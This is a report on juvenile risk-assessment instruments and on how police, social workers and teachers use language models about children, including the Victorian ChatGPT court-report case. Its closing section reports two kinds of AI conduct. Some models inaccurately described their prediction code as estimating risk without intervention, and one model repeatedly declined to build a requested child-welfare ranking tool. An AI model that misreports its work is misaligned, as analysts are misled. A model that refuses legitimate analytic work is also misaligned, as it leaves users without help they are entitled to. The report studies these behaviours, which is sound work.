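# Juvenile Risk Assessment and Its Lessons for Using Language Models in Decisions About Children

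## What youth risk instruments are and how they spread

A youth risk instrument is a fixed form on which an adult rates a child on set factors, such as past offences, friends and schooling, to estimate the chance that the child will offend again. Courts and probation departments across the United States use these forms to help decide whether to lock a child up, how closely to supervise one who stays at home, and which services to provide. Statistical prediction of crime goes back to the 1920s and came into serious use in juvenile justice in the 1970s, so there is a long record of what happens when adults score or label children by their predicted risk. That record is now also relevant to language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because police officers, caseworkers and teachers ask them about individual children.

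Officials use the forms at several points in a case. At intake, court or probation staff choose between formal proceedings and diversion, an informal programme outside the court. If the case goes ahead, a judge or another official decides whether the child waits for the hearing at home or in detention. The case then moves to adjudication, the juvenile court's equivalent of a guilty verdict, and disposition, its equivalent of sentencing. Later, staff set the level of supervision, pick services and plan the child's release. St. John, Murphy and Liberman (2020), in *Recommendations for Addressing Racial Bias in Risk and Needs Assessment*, point out that no single form fits all of these decisions. Detention is the clearest case. The official also wants to know whether the child will come back for the hearing, and a form for predicting new offences does not cover that.

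Practice varies a good deal from place to place. Baird, Healy and colleagues (2013) studied ten jurisdictions for *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice*. They found that probation officers in Florida used one form to set supervision levels and choose services, while staff in Arizona's secure facilities used another to help decide on placement and release. Some forms are short checklists that only sort children into low, moderate and high risk. Others require interviews with the child and parents and a search of records, and also identify what may be driving the offending. Neither kind prescribes a decision. Vincent, Guy and Grisso (2012) stress in *Risk Assessment in Juvenile Justice*, a guidebook for courts and agencies, that no score means a child must go to a facility and that these forms are no substitute for a mental health assessment.

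### One boy, three assessments

Dean is an invented fifteen-year-old. On the way home from school he punched a classmate, who needed stitches in his lip, and took his phone. He has been on probation once before, for shoplifting, and has been in two earlier fights in his street. He skips school, is failing two subjects and smokes cannabis some weekends. Two of his closest friends have police records. He gets on with both his parents. He lives with his mother, who works nights and sets a curfew that she seldom enforces and he ignores. He plays football for a club, and the coach drives him home after practice. He regrets the punch and says he does not need any help. The court wants a report before disposition.

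A probation officer who works without a form reads the file, talks to Dean and his mother, and writes down what she thinks. Forming an opinion this way, without a fixed list of factors or scoring rules, is called unstructured judgment. An officer whose last robbery case went badly may dwell on the stolen phone and recommend custody, while a colleague may give more weight to the coach and recommend probation. Neither has to state which facts counted, or how much, so nobody can check the opinion point by point or work out later where it went wrong.

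An actuarial instrument takes the weighing out of the officer's hands. She scores a fixed list of items, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a risk level. One widely used example is the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, or YLS/CMI, whose manual is Hoge and Andrews (2021), *Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory 2.0*. It has 42 items in eight areas, and the officer puts a cross against each one that applies. Dean's form might look like this:

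| Area | Items | Dean's crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Prior and current offences | 5 | 1 (earlier probation) |
| Family and parenting | 6 | 3 (weak supervision, inconsistent rules, hard to control) |
| Education and employment | 7 | 2 (low achievement, truancy) |
| Peers | 4 | 2 (delinquent friends, delinquent acquaintances) |
| Substance abuse | 5 | 1 (occasional drug use) |
| Leisure | 3 | 1 (could make better use of his time) |
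| Personality and behaviour | 7 | 2 (physical aggression, poor frustration tolerance) |
| Attitudes | 5 | 1 (not seeking help) |
| Total | 42 | 13 |

For a boy living in the community, 0 to 9 is low risk, 10 to 21 moderate, 22 to 31 high and 32 to 42 very high, so Dean's 13 points make him moderate risk. In custody, the same score would be low risk, because the low band for boys there runs up to 19. The bands also differ by sex, and a girl in the community reaches the high band at 20 points instead of 22. Hoge and Andrews set these levels by comparison with other young offenders, so "moderate" describes Dean's risk relative to theirs and does not correspond to a fixed probability of a new offence.

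The scoring is deliberately simple, with one point for each cross, so an earlier spell in custody counts as much as having no personal interests. The officer can mark an area as a strength, but this does not lower the total. She records depression, a history of abuse or a learning disability in a separate part of the form, which does not affect the score either. If she lacks the information for more than four items, the assessment is invalid.

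Personal judgment still enters in two places. The first is the scoring of individual items. Whether a mother's supervision is "inadequate" is a matter of opinion, and Hoge and Andrews acknowledge this. They assume that trained professionals can make such judgments, and they supply a guide to each item. The form is therefore actuarial in how it combines the answers but much less so in how the officer arrives at them. The second is the override, a box that lets the officer depart from the level that the total gives. Hoge and Andrews want officers to use it only in rare circumstances and to give written reasons. In *Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, Pennsylvania's Juvenile Court Judges' Commission (JCJC) defines "rare" as no more than 5 to 10 per cent of a year's assessments.

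Structured professional judgment keeps the fixed list and drops the sum. The Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, or SAVRY, works this way for adolescents between about 12 and 18. PAR, its publisher, divides the 24 risk items into three groups:

- ten historical items, among them earlier violence, other offending, childhood maltreatment, criminality in the parents and poor school achievement;
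- six social and contextual items, such as delinquent friends, rejection by peers, weak parental management and a disorganised neighbourhood;
- eight individual items, including impulsiveness, trouble managing anger, low empathy, substance use and low commitment to school.

The assessor rates each of these low, moderate or high, using descriptions in the manual. She then marks six protective items as present or absent: involvement in worthwhile activities, strong social support, strong attachments, a positive attitude to intervention and authority, commitment to school, and a resilient personality.

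For Dean, she might rate peer delinquency high and history of violence moderate, and mark the football club and his bond with the coach as protective. She does not add up the ratings. She considers them together with anything else she knows about him, and decides whether his risk is low, moderate or high. She might write "moderate" and add that the risk would probably fall if he stayed with the club and someone were at home in the evenings. The list ensures that she considers both his friends and his coach, but it does not determine her conclusion.

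The two forms also cover different outcomes. Hoge's *Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* describes an instrument for both violent and non-violent antisocial behaviour. *Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, by Borum, Lodewijks and colleagues, covers only violence, defined as battery severe enough to cause an injury needing medical attention, a threat with a weapon in hand, or forcible sexual assault. Dean's punch meets that definition because it caused an injury that needed stitches. Another shoplifting trip would not, so an assessor could properly rate him higher on one form than on the other.

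The field has long disagreed about how much discretion to give assessors. Vincent and colleagues recommend only instruments that allow some guided discretion, whether actuarial or not, because a form built on group data will not fit every child and may leave out something important about a particular child. Baird and colleagues want a short list of items with a strong statistical link to later offending, because every weakly related item makes the risk levels less distinct. The dispute is partly about purpose. Someone who only wants to sort children by risk can do without most of the 42 items, but someone planning a year of probation needs to know about the truancy and the missing curfew. It is also partly about evidence, since several members of the advisory board to Baird's study did not accept that the simpler forms had done much better.

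### What can change and what cannot

Both forms mix static and dynamic factors. No intervention can improve a static factor, such as the age at which a child first offended or a record of earlier violence, though a child can add to a record. Dynamic factors, such as drug use, delinquent friends, inconsistent discipline at home and poor schoolwork, can get better or worse. Of the eight areas in the YLS/CMI, only offence history is static. The SAVRY's historical group is mostly static, while its other two groups are mostly dynamic.

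The mixture of static and dynamic factors matters because children change fast. If a form held only static factors, a child who scored high at thirteen would still score high at sixteen, whatever had happened in between. Dynamic factors give staff something they can help change and a reason to assess the child again. Kitzmiller, Paruk and Cavanagh (2022), in *Criminogenic Risk Score Trajectories of Justice-Involved Youth*, note that experts advise regular reassessment for this reason, with possible early dismissal from supervision when the risk has dropped.

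A factor that predicts offending across a group may not cause it in a particular child. Vincent and colleagues contrast two young people who both use drugs. One steals to pay for them, while the other's drug use is unrelated to any offence. Treatment for drug use might reduce the first one's offending but would not reduce the second's. Whether a factor predicts offending can also depend on age. Smoking or substance use before twelve is associated with later delinquency, but at fifteen it is not, because experimenting is common by then.

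A worked example in the YLS/CMI manual shows why reassessment is appealing and how easily judgment can enter it. Hoge and Andrews describe Jack, a fictional fourteen-year-old with three new convictions for breaking and entering and seven earlier ones, who scores 19, near the top of the moderate band. Six months later he has joined a basketball programme, his schoolwork is improving and he has committed no new offence, and his rating drops to low. But at follow-up he is still rated high on offence history and family circumstances and moderate in three other areas. Under the manual's bands, those five ratings add up to at least 12 points, but the low range for a boy in the community ends at 9. Either the example contains an error, or someone decided that Jack was doing well enough to be rated low and did not explain the departure from the score.

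### From parole boards to juvenile courts

The first prediction tables were for adults. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a method for estimating which Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole, and the state used it for decades. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck were developing their own tables at Harvard, and they later produced one for predicting which young schoolchildren would become delinquent. In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) trace this work to the belief that people of an inborn inferior type commit most crime. Parole boards of the time wanted to separate prisoners who could reform from those they thought they should hold as long as the law allowed, and tables offered a way to do this. Stevenson and Cox do not conclude that these origins discredit today's instruments,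 and they observe that a judge relying on intuition can follow the same logic. But they worry that the label "high risk" may still suggest a kind of person when much of the risk comes from the person's circumstances.

Juvenile agencies began using statistical risk scales in the 1970s. The early scales usually had fewer than a dozen items, mostly about past offences, and researchers tended to build each one from a single jurisdiction's records. In the 1990s the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office published a strategy for serious and chronic young offenders, in which it urged agencies to pair an actuarial risk form with a separate assessment of each child's needs. In a 2002 juvenile justice act, Congress called for helping states design and use risk assessment. The instruments grew longer as designers added dynamic factors, then strengths and the child's readiness for change. By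 2013, according to Baird and colleagues, the newest generation had between 42 and about 150 items.

Universities, non-profit organisations and government research units did most of the early work on risk instruments, and companies now sell ready-made forms to agencies anywhere. MHS, which publishes the YLS/CMI, charges $126 for a pack of 25 forms and $121 for the manual. Buying an instrument spares a small county the cost of building one, but the instrument may have been developed on children who differ from the county's own. St. John and colleagues report that every state had at least one instrument available by 2017. The 34 states with a statewide form used more than twenty different ones, and about half of those states had bought theirs. Kitzmiller and colleagues cite a count of 42 states whose laws or probation policies supported the use of risk assessment as of 2020. That support does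 not guarantee that officers use an instrument in each case, so the count does not show how many children they actually assess.

The people who promoted the forms for children had different aims from Burgess's parole board. They wanted to replace decisions that depended on which officer or judge a child happened to meet, and they wanted fewer children in locked facilities. They had two reasons for the second aim. Most young people who offend stop by early adulthood; Vincent and colleagues put the share of boys who go on offending chronically at 8 to 10 per cent. Intervention can also itself do harm, partly by mixing children with more serious offenders. The guidebook cites a twenty-year study of low-income young people in Montreal, in which those who received even a minor juvenile justice measure were twice as likely to be arrested in adulthood as others with the same behaviour problems who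 received none. Courts do not choose children at random, so some of that gap may reflect differences that the researchers could not measure. Reformers valued an instrument that could identify low-risk children as much as one that could identify dangerous ones, because a low score gives an official a defensible reason to leave a child alone.

A language model is an AI system that a developer trains on a large body of text until it can write a fluent answer to almost any question. If an officer types in Dean's story and asks whether he will offend again, the model produces a few paragraphs of prose, perhaps including the word "moderate". The YLS/CMI's 13 out of 42 is based on a published list of items, a rule for adding them up and a comparison group. The model's answer has no fixed items or cut-off, and it can change if the officer words the question slightly differently.

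## How police, caseworkers and teachers use language models about children

An officer might type Dean's story into a chatbot and ask whether he will offend again. This is the most direct way to consult a language model about a child, and such cases are the hardest to find on record. Most documented cases began with an adult who wanted help with paperwork and pasted in notes about a child or let software write up a meeting. Asking a general-purpose model about a particular child is an informal consultation when no agency procedure provides for it. The adult alone decides what to include, colleagues seldom see the question, and the answer can reach a court or a child's permanent file with nothing to mark where it came from.

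### Drafting, summarising and asking for a judgment

Dean's probation officer could use a model in three ways. She could give it her bullet points about his home and ask it to draft the family section of her court report. She could give it his police records, school reports and old case notes and ask for a one-page summary. Or she could ask it to judge how likely he is to hurt someone and whether he should stay at home until the hearing. When she asks for a draft, she lets the model choose the words. When she asks for a summary, she also lets it choose which facts she will read, and when she asks for a judgment, she lets it weigh the facts.

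Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for England's Department for Education, uses a similar division, taken from a study of office workers. Its categories are creation, information and advice. Advice includes guidance on how to make a decision, but analysis, meaning finding a new insight in data, is grouped with summaries under information. It is easy to move from asking for information to asking for advice. An officer who asks for a summary of Dean's file and adds "what are the main concerns?" has asked for a judgment, probably without thinking of it as one.

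### A court report in Victoria

The best-documented case is from the Australian state of Victoria. Most of what is known about it comes from *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published in September 2024.

In or around September 2023, a child protection worker in the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT to draft a protection application report. In such a report, the department tells the Children's Court what risks a child faces, how far the parents can keep the child safe, and what it recommends. The case concerned a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of hearing about the charges, the department had investigated and gone to court, which had made interim orders removing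 the child from the parents' care. The worker's report was meant to support the department's application for a final order.

One passage recorded that the father had reportedly used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage presented the same doll as a notable strength of the family, because the parents had supported the child's development by providing "age-appropriate toys". Elsewhere the text referred to "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with caring and supportive parenting.

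The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, and the department submitted it to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's legal officers read it. The officer found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate, suspected ChatGPT, and reported the concern. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report and submit a new one. It also told the people affected, some of whom described feeling anxious and overwhelmed. In December 2023 it notified the regulator. Neither the department nor the court changed its decision about the child as a result of the errors.

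The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into full paragraphs, but claimed to have removed names before typing anything in and to have checked the output. Colleagues said the worker had entered clients' names while showing them how to use the tool. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal information. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written, and someone trying to save time was unlikely to remove them all and put them back afterwards. Someone checking the output carefully would also have noticed the doll.

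Nobody could check what the worker had asked ChatGPT. The department's logs record only that an employee opened the website. The questions and answers are kept in the employee's own account, and the worker had resigned, which limited the department's inquiries. The worker reported about a month of regular use, while colleagues reported three or four months or longer. The worker said they had also used it for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports.

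The department then had senior staff review all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over twelve months. They found 100, about one in eight, with signs that someone might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, nonsensical references and praise that caseworkers do not normally write, such as a parent's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". One description of a messy home mentioned pizza boxes, a musty smell and mildew creeping up the bathroom walls. A reader of the file cannot tell whether a worker saw all of that or typed in "house very untidy" and ChatGPT added the details.

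The figure of 100 is therefore rough. The department already had concerns about how thorough the unit's risk assessments were, and reviewers often could not decide whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from bad practice, and sometimes disagreed with one another. They may also have missed cases in which a worker had edited the text well. The one-in-eight rate cannot be applied to the whole department, because the reviewers were looking at the unit of a known user. They thought that none of the other cases had affected the assessment of risk as badly as the doll passage had. OVIC read nine sample documents and agreed.

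The only department-wide figure is that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees, almost 13 per cent, opened the ChatGPT website on a department device between July and December 2023. The count includes both child protection workers and staff who never deal with a family, and it doesn't distinguish a single visit from daily use. It also excludes use on personal phones. In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed all the employees who had opened the site to ask for examples of constructive and safe use. Ten replied, listing uses that included translation, study and writing documents.

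In its response, the department accepted that it had breached the state's privacy principles but called the court report an isolated incident and said that staff use of such tools was "not prolific". It also maintained that the investigation had not found any staff generating content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected that last claim, because the court report was such a case, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar sites for child protection staff. The evidence does not strongly support either side on how common the practice was. The department could not see what its staff typed, so it had no basis for saying that they rarely typed anything sensitive.

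### How drafting changed the assessment of risk

The Victorian worker wanted ChatGPT to write text for a protection application report, and nothing in the record suggests that the worker also asked it how much danger the child was in. But the report needs text on the family's strengths and protective factors as well as on risks. A model asked to write up a family's strengths will produce some, and suitable toys in the home are an obvious one to mention. Once the sentence about toys is in the report, it counts in the parents' favour when a judge or a manager weighs up the danger, as a protective item marked "present" on the SAVRY does. An assessor has to decide to mark the SAVRY item, though, and in Victoria perhaps nobody made such a decision about the toys.

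The department's own reviewers similarly thought that the positive wording minimised the risk to the child, and that an assessment that understates harm could lead the department to intervene too little. They also objected to individual words. "Alleged" is a normal way to refer to charges that no court has decided, but "misconduct" is a mild word for what the file described, and the phrase made the matter sound less serious.

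ChatGPT's mistake about the doll has two possible explanations, which lead to different expectations of better models. OVIC inferred that the worker had entered information about the case and that ChatGPT had failed to understand its context. That is plausible for a model from 2023. A current model given the whole file would be much more likely to notice that the same doll appears twice with opposite meanings. OVIC allowed for such improvement by tying its position to the limitations of the tools at the time. The other possibility is that the worker pasted in only the notes for one section, which mentioned the toys but not the father's use of the doll. A better model would not have helped then, because it would not have had that fact either. Without the worker's prompts, nobody can tell which of these happened.

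The same thing could happen to Dean, though the facts of his case are much less dramatic. Suppose his officer's notes read, "Regrets punch. Says doesn't need help. Mum works nights, sets curfew, not kept." A model asked to turn these into professional prose might write, "Dean has expressed genuine remorse and benefits from a caring home in which his mother sets clear expectations." Each phrase has some basis in the notes, yet Dean's home and his refusal of help account for four of his 13 points on the YLS/CMI. A slightly different request could turn the punch and the two street fights into "an escalating pattern of violence". The officer may accept either version because she recognises the facts and the sentences are better than hers.

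### Note-taking in British children's services

The Victorian worker acted without permission, but many councils in Britain have bought tools for the purpose, so their use is official and easier to study. These tools usually record a conversation, transcribe it and turn the transcript into a document. They run on the same general kind of model as ChatGPT, as Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, explains in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a February 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care.

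CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the institute's research as finding that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care. The figure includes adult services and counts councils, so it doesn't show how many children's files contain such notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) also reports that dozens of English authorities are running pilots. Some of these tools sort what people said at an assessment meeting into the fields of a standard template.

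Language models appeal to social workers because they could reduce paperwork. Research in Practice cites a survey in which 350 British social workers reported an average week of 45 hours, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers. Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council in Scotland, found that its children and families staff were working nine hours a week beyond their paid time. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, told the CELCIS webinar that he could not afford more administrative staff, so he tried a product called Magic Notes. In a pilot, the adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on administration, and the council then extended the tool to all of social work. By February 2026 it had trained 1,100 people but had only about 300 regular users, because Morgan made the training compulsory and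 left use of the tool optional.

Staff there use Magic Notes in any meeting, including initial referral discussions, planning meetings about a child, and conversations with a child about how school is going. The tool turns a recording of the meeting into a written note with a list of actions. A staff member must edit every note, take responsibility for it and copy it into Mosaic, the council's case system. The note then stays on the child's record, which the child can ask to read as an adult. Morgan thinks the files are now more detailed and accurate. He also says staff pay more attention to the people in a meeting when they don't have to take notes.

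He describes the tool as a Dictaphone and a typist in one, and says the council does not ask it to analyse anything. That is a fair description of a transcript but fits a summary less well, because someone or something has to decide what to leave out of an hour's talk. If a child mentions in passing that an uncle has moved in, the remark is in the recording, but it will be in the file only if the summary includes it or the social worker remembers it.

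The Ada Lovelace Institute studied how well this works by interviewing 39 people, mostly social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 (CASCAIDr, 2026). Most were pleased with the tools. Bruff reports that the time saved ranged from half of all document work to two or three minutes here and there. Some had been able to keep normal working hours for the first time in years, and one social worker used the time to message children and ask about their day, which she had rarely been able to do before.

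They also described errors. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one tool noted suicidal ideation in a client who had never mentioned it, though the social worker caught the mistake before it went into the case note. Another interviewee had seen notes on a child's file that contained the wrong names, or somebody's talk about a cat, because a colleague had not proofread them properly. Others disliked the formal, academic style. An error rate can't be calculated from these 39 interviews.

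How well people check therefore matters a great deal, and practice varies. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reproduces the institute's finding that social workers take full responsibility for these tools but vary widely in how reliable they think them. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of councils' approach to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Employers' hopes for the saved time conflict with careful checking. One manager wanted to find out whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two, and one social worker said that colleagues discussed the time saved more often than the quality of the tool's writing. Research in Practice reports from its own interviews that AI moves some of the work from writing notes to checking them, and that the checking can take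 a long time. If a council has already filled the saved hours with extra visits, social workers have less time to read the notes properly.

In Dumfries and Galloway, line managers also check that records are personal to the child and do not read as though AI had produced them. The first aim is sensible, but the second can hide errors. Strange phrasing made the legal officer in Victoria suspicious. If a manager removes such phrasing from a note without going back to the recording, any false statement stays in the note and is harder for the next reader to notice.

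### Searching and summarising a child's file

Councils have also begun to use AI on existing records. North Yorkshire, in England, built a search tool that indexes everything in its system. A social worker types a question in ordinary language and gets a summary drawn from case notes, reports and other documents. In a time audit that Research in Practice describes, finding a child's safety plan took about 10 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

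When a question has one right answer, such as where the safety plan is, using a language model is close to ordinary searching, and the social worker can check the answer by opening the plan. But if she asks "Has this boy been violent before?", a summary that misses one old case note about a fight will read as smoothly as one that includes it, and an audit of speed would not pick up the omission. Reading the whole file takes longer, but she may also find things she did not think to ask about, such as Dean's football coach.

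The same publication lists care plans and case summaries among the documents that AI can draft from a child's record, and also mentions analysis. It reports that trust in AI for making decisions is low because of poor accuracy and bias, and it describes much more scope for AI in administration than in relationships and decisions. This distinction is reasonable, but a care plan combines administrative work with an explanation of why a child is or is not safe at home. That explanation is a judgment, whoever writes the first draft.

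### Youth-care files in Eindhoven

In the Dutch city of Eindhoven, as in Victoria, ordinary staff leaked personal data through public AI websites. The municipality examined what employees had uploaded to these sites between 23 September and 23 October 2025 and found many files with personal data about residents and staff. Lintermans reports on an AI vendor's blog that a council letter listed records under the Youth Act, the Dutch law on youth care, along with internal reports and CVs, mostly from social services. The municipality reported the leak to the national data protection authority and blocked ChatGPT and similar sites. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's note on the case, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience and says its scope is unclear.

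Unlike Victoria's department, Eindhoven could identify the kinds of file uploaded as well as the visits. But an upload does not show why an employee made it. The employee may have wanted a letter translated, a long file condensed or an opinion on whether a child should go into care. The case is good evidence that whole documents about young people, and not only a few typed sentences, end up in general-purpose tools, but it is no evidence that anyone used the answers to judge a child's risk.

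### Police reports

The best-documented police use of language models is drafting reports. *Critical Case Studies* (2026), from a task force convened by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, describes police departments across the country as beginning to use AI to write incident reports. The software drafts a narrative from an officer's body camera audio and other information the officer supplies. The finished report typically goes to prosecutors and, when the suspect is a child, can also reach intake staff.

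The task force also examined general-purpose tools, but for public defenders, who might use them to do research, review documents and draft motions. Its examples are hypothetical and meant to show agencies how to reason about such tools. There appears to be no documented case of a police officer asking a general-purpose model to rate a particular child's risk, or of a drafting product distorting a child's record. The discussion of Dean below is therefore only an illustration.

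Suppose the officer who attended after the punch wore a body camera, which recorded Dean, the classmate and two bystanders all talking at once. A language model drafting the report from that recording might write that Dean "punched the victim and took his phone" or that he "punched the victim in order to take his phone". The second wording describes a robbery, while the first could also describe a fight followed by a theft. The officer might accept either when he checks the draft at the end of his shift, since both match what he remembers hearing. The wording could affect the charge and, through it, the offence history that every later assessor scores. Because that history is a static factor, a mistake in it would stay with Dean longer than one about his friends or schoolwork.

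### Schools

Teachers also write a great deal about individual children. A behaviour plan records what triggers a pupil's behaviour, how staff should respond and what the pupil must work on. A special-education plan sets out a child's needs and the support the school or local authority will provide. A teacher drafting either with a language model would give it incident logs, test results and her own impressions, and the finished plan would go into the pupil's file and to the parents. Research in Practice includes education, health and care plans, England's special-education plans, among the documents generative AI can draft, but it is describing children's social care, so this is only indirect evidence about what teachers do.

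A teacher might instead ask for a judgment, pasting a violent story from a pupil's exercise book into a chatbot and asking whether the boy is a threat. The answer could reassure her, or she could take it to the head teacher, who might call the police. There appears to be no published case that traces such a question from the teacher's prompt to what happened to the pupil, and no investigation of a school comparable to the one in Victoria. One reason may be that these questions leave little record. The Victorian department learned of its case because the text went before a court and a lawyer read it closely. A teacher's question leaves no document unless she acts on the answer, and even then the file may record only that she was concerned.

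School records also affect scores on the formal instruments, because a probation officer rating Dean on education would get much of her information from his school. If a language model drafting his behaviour plan had changed a teacher's note that he "sometimes loses his temper in maths" to "exhibits persistent aggressive behaviour in class", the officer would have good reason to add a cross. His total would then depend partly on a description that no adult at the school had come up with, even though the officer had followed the manual correctly.

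## What exactly is being predicted

The notes that teachers, police and probation officers make about Dean affect his score. Official records also determine whether a prediction about him counts as correct. Researchers who build and test youth risk instruments cannot watch what children do, so they search agency databases for a new arrest, a court finding or a return to custody.

### Behaviour and the record of it

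The Virginia Department of Juvenile Justice measures reoffending in three ways. A rearrest is either a new juvenile complaint that goes to court on a petition (the juvenile equivalent of a charge) or an arrest as an adult, regardless of what the court decides. A reconviction requires a finding of delinquency or guilt. A reincarceration requires a return to secure confinement after such a finding.

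Suppose Dean hits another boy next spring. If nobody reports it, or if intake staff settle the complaint informally, he has not reoffended by any of these measures. If the judge dismisses the case, Dean has a rearrest but no reconviction. If the judge finds against him and extends his probation, he has a rearrest and a reconviction but no reincarceration. His record for the same punch depends on what the other boy, the police, the intake officer and the judge did.

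Arrests capture more offending than court findings do, but they include children who did nothing. Court findings remove many of those mistakes but also depend on the choices of prosecutors and judges. Baird and colleagues mainly used a new adjudication within twelve months as their outcome, but for children leaving secure facilities in two sites, they could find out only whether the child had returned to an institution.

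Local policy changes the figures too. Solano County in California kept most low-risk children off formal probation, so the children Baird and colleagues could follow there were a riskier group than elsewhere. Of those the county's forms rated moderate, 42 per cent had a new adjudication within a year. In Virginia, which used a different form, children rated high had the same rate, so neither label means much unless the place and the outcome are also given.

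Differences in policing can distort the records even when children behave identically. Suppose two districts each have 100 young people, and 40 in each commit an offence this year. Police detect a quarter of the offenders in one district and half in the other, so the records show 10 offenders and 20. A model trained on those records would rate a child in the more heavily policed district as twice as risky. Its predictions would look accurate against next year's records, since police would again detect 10 and 20. Children in that district would also build up longer offence histories, which most instruments score, so the difference in policing would count against them twice. The same distortion occurs where police watch one racial group more closely than another.

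### When help hides the risk

Records also reflect what officials did for a child. Suppose a court has dealt with 100 boys whose files look like Dean's. The judge gave 80 of them a mentor, and 8 of those reoffended. The other 20 had no mentor, and 8 of them reoffended. In total, 16 of the 100 reoffended, so a model trained on these records would give the next such boy a risk of 16 per cent. A judge might see that low figure and decide he doesn't need a mentor, but without one his risk is 40 per cent.

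This problem is called decision dependency. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes it for child-welfare hotlines, where a worker decides whether to "screen in" a call, that is, investigate the family. An investigated family may also get services, which may prevent the next call. A model trained on all the calls will therefore underestimate the risk for the families who benefit most from help.

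The mistake is to estimate one quantity and use it as another. Let Y be 1 if a boy reoffends and 0 if he does not, and let X be everything in his file. E[Y | X] is the average of Y among boys with the same X, under whatever decisions officials made at the time, and is 0.16 in the example. Let Y(0) be the outcome a boy would have had without a mentor. E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome for the same boys if none of them had been given a mentor, and is 0.40. A judge deciding whether to provide a mentor needs to know E[Y(0) | X].

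Nobody can observe Y(0) for the 80 boys who had mentors, but an analyst can estimate it from the 20 who did not by calculating E[Y | X, T = 0], where T = 0 marks the boys without a mentor. This works only if some boys similar to those with mentors went without one, one boy's mentor did not affect how another boy behaved, and X includes everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the boy's later conduct. If the judge gave mentors to the boys who seemed angriest in court, and the file does not mention anger, the other 20 were easier cases and 40 per cent is too low for the group as a whole.

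Coston and colleagues acknowledge that no test can confirm that X is complete. They think completeness may be a reasonable assumption for hotline calls, because the data include most of what the call worker used. The assumption is harder to accept for a juvenile court, where the judge meets the child and hears from the family.

The usual way of testing a model makes this error hard to find. A model that correctly gave all these boys a 40 per cent risk would look wrong against a record in which 16 per cent reoffended, while the misleading model would look right. Conversely, if custody makes some children more likely to offend, a record full of children who went to custody will overstate the risk for similar children who stay at home. Decision dependency also affects the youth instruments, because most agencies in Baird's study used the instruments' scores to set supervision levels. Close supervision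 may prevent some offences and bring others to light, and a twelve-month adjudication rate cannot separate the two effects.

### Language models that write prediction code

An agency analyst can now ask a language model to write a prediction program, so what the program predicts may depend on the model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested whether models allow for decision dependency in such programs. They gave eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of hotline records and ten sample rows. They asked for code to predict which children would be reported to the hotline again within six months, to inform future screening decisions. According to the description, families whose cases were screened in received counselling, home visits and other services. The records were synthetic but based on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In the real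 data, an estimated 30 per cent of children would have been reported again without an investigation and 20 per cent with one. The synthetic data doubled that gap.

Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of the prompt that varied in how much guidance they added, and sent each version to each model 30 times. They counted an answer as correct if the code used an accepted method of estimating risk without an investigation, such as training only on screened-out cases. Six of the models date from before September 2026, and the five newer ones include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

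| Guidance added to the child-welfare prompt | Older models correct | Newer models correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% |
| Plain account of how screening can affect outcomes and how staff will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| The same, with a brief mention of risk if screened out | 56% | 99% |
| The same, with "high risk" defined as risk if screened out | 68% | 100% |
| Formula for the target, with the main assumption | 93% | 100% |
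| Instruction to train only on screened-out cases | 99% | 100% |
| Formula, assumption and instruction together | 99% | 100% |

The 23 per cent is an average across models that performed very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code in 24 of 30 unguided attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did, although it mentioned the problem in 28 of its explanations. Across the newer models, 57 per cent of the unguided answers (86 of 150) described the problem in the text but did not correct it in the code. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate risk without intervention, but an analyst who ran the code without reading the text would have missed it. Some of the older models' answers were worse, because they wrongly described the code as predicting what the risk would be without an investigation.

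The newer models could do the right analysis when given a few plain sentences about the setting. Without those sentences, most of them took the recorded outcome as the target. Analysts may not notice this mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92 per cent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

Correct code can still rest on a bad assumption. When the prompt told the newer models only to train on screened-out cases, 36 per cent of their child-welfare answers named at least one of the conditions that make this method valid. The method also does not address the weakness of the outcome. A new call to the hotline is a sign that a neighbour or teacher was worried, and some children come to harm without anyone calling. Zhang and Coston's rates exclude 44 child-welfare answers, nearly all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6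 Sol, in which the model declined to build a tool for ranking individual children.

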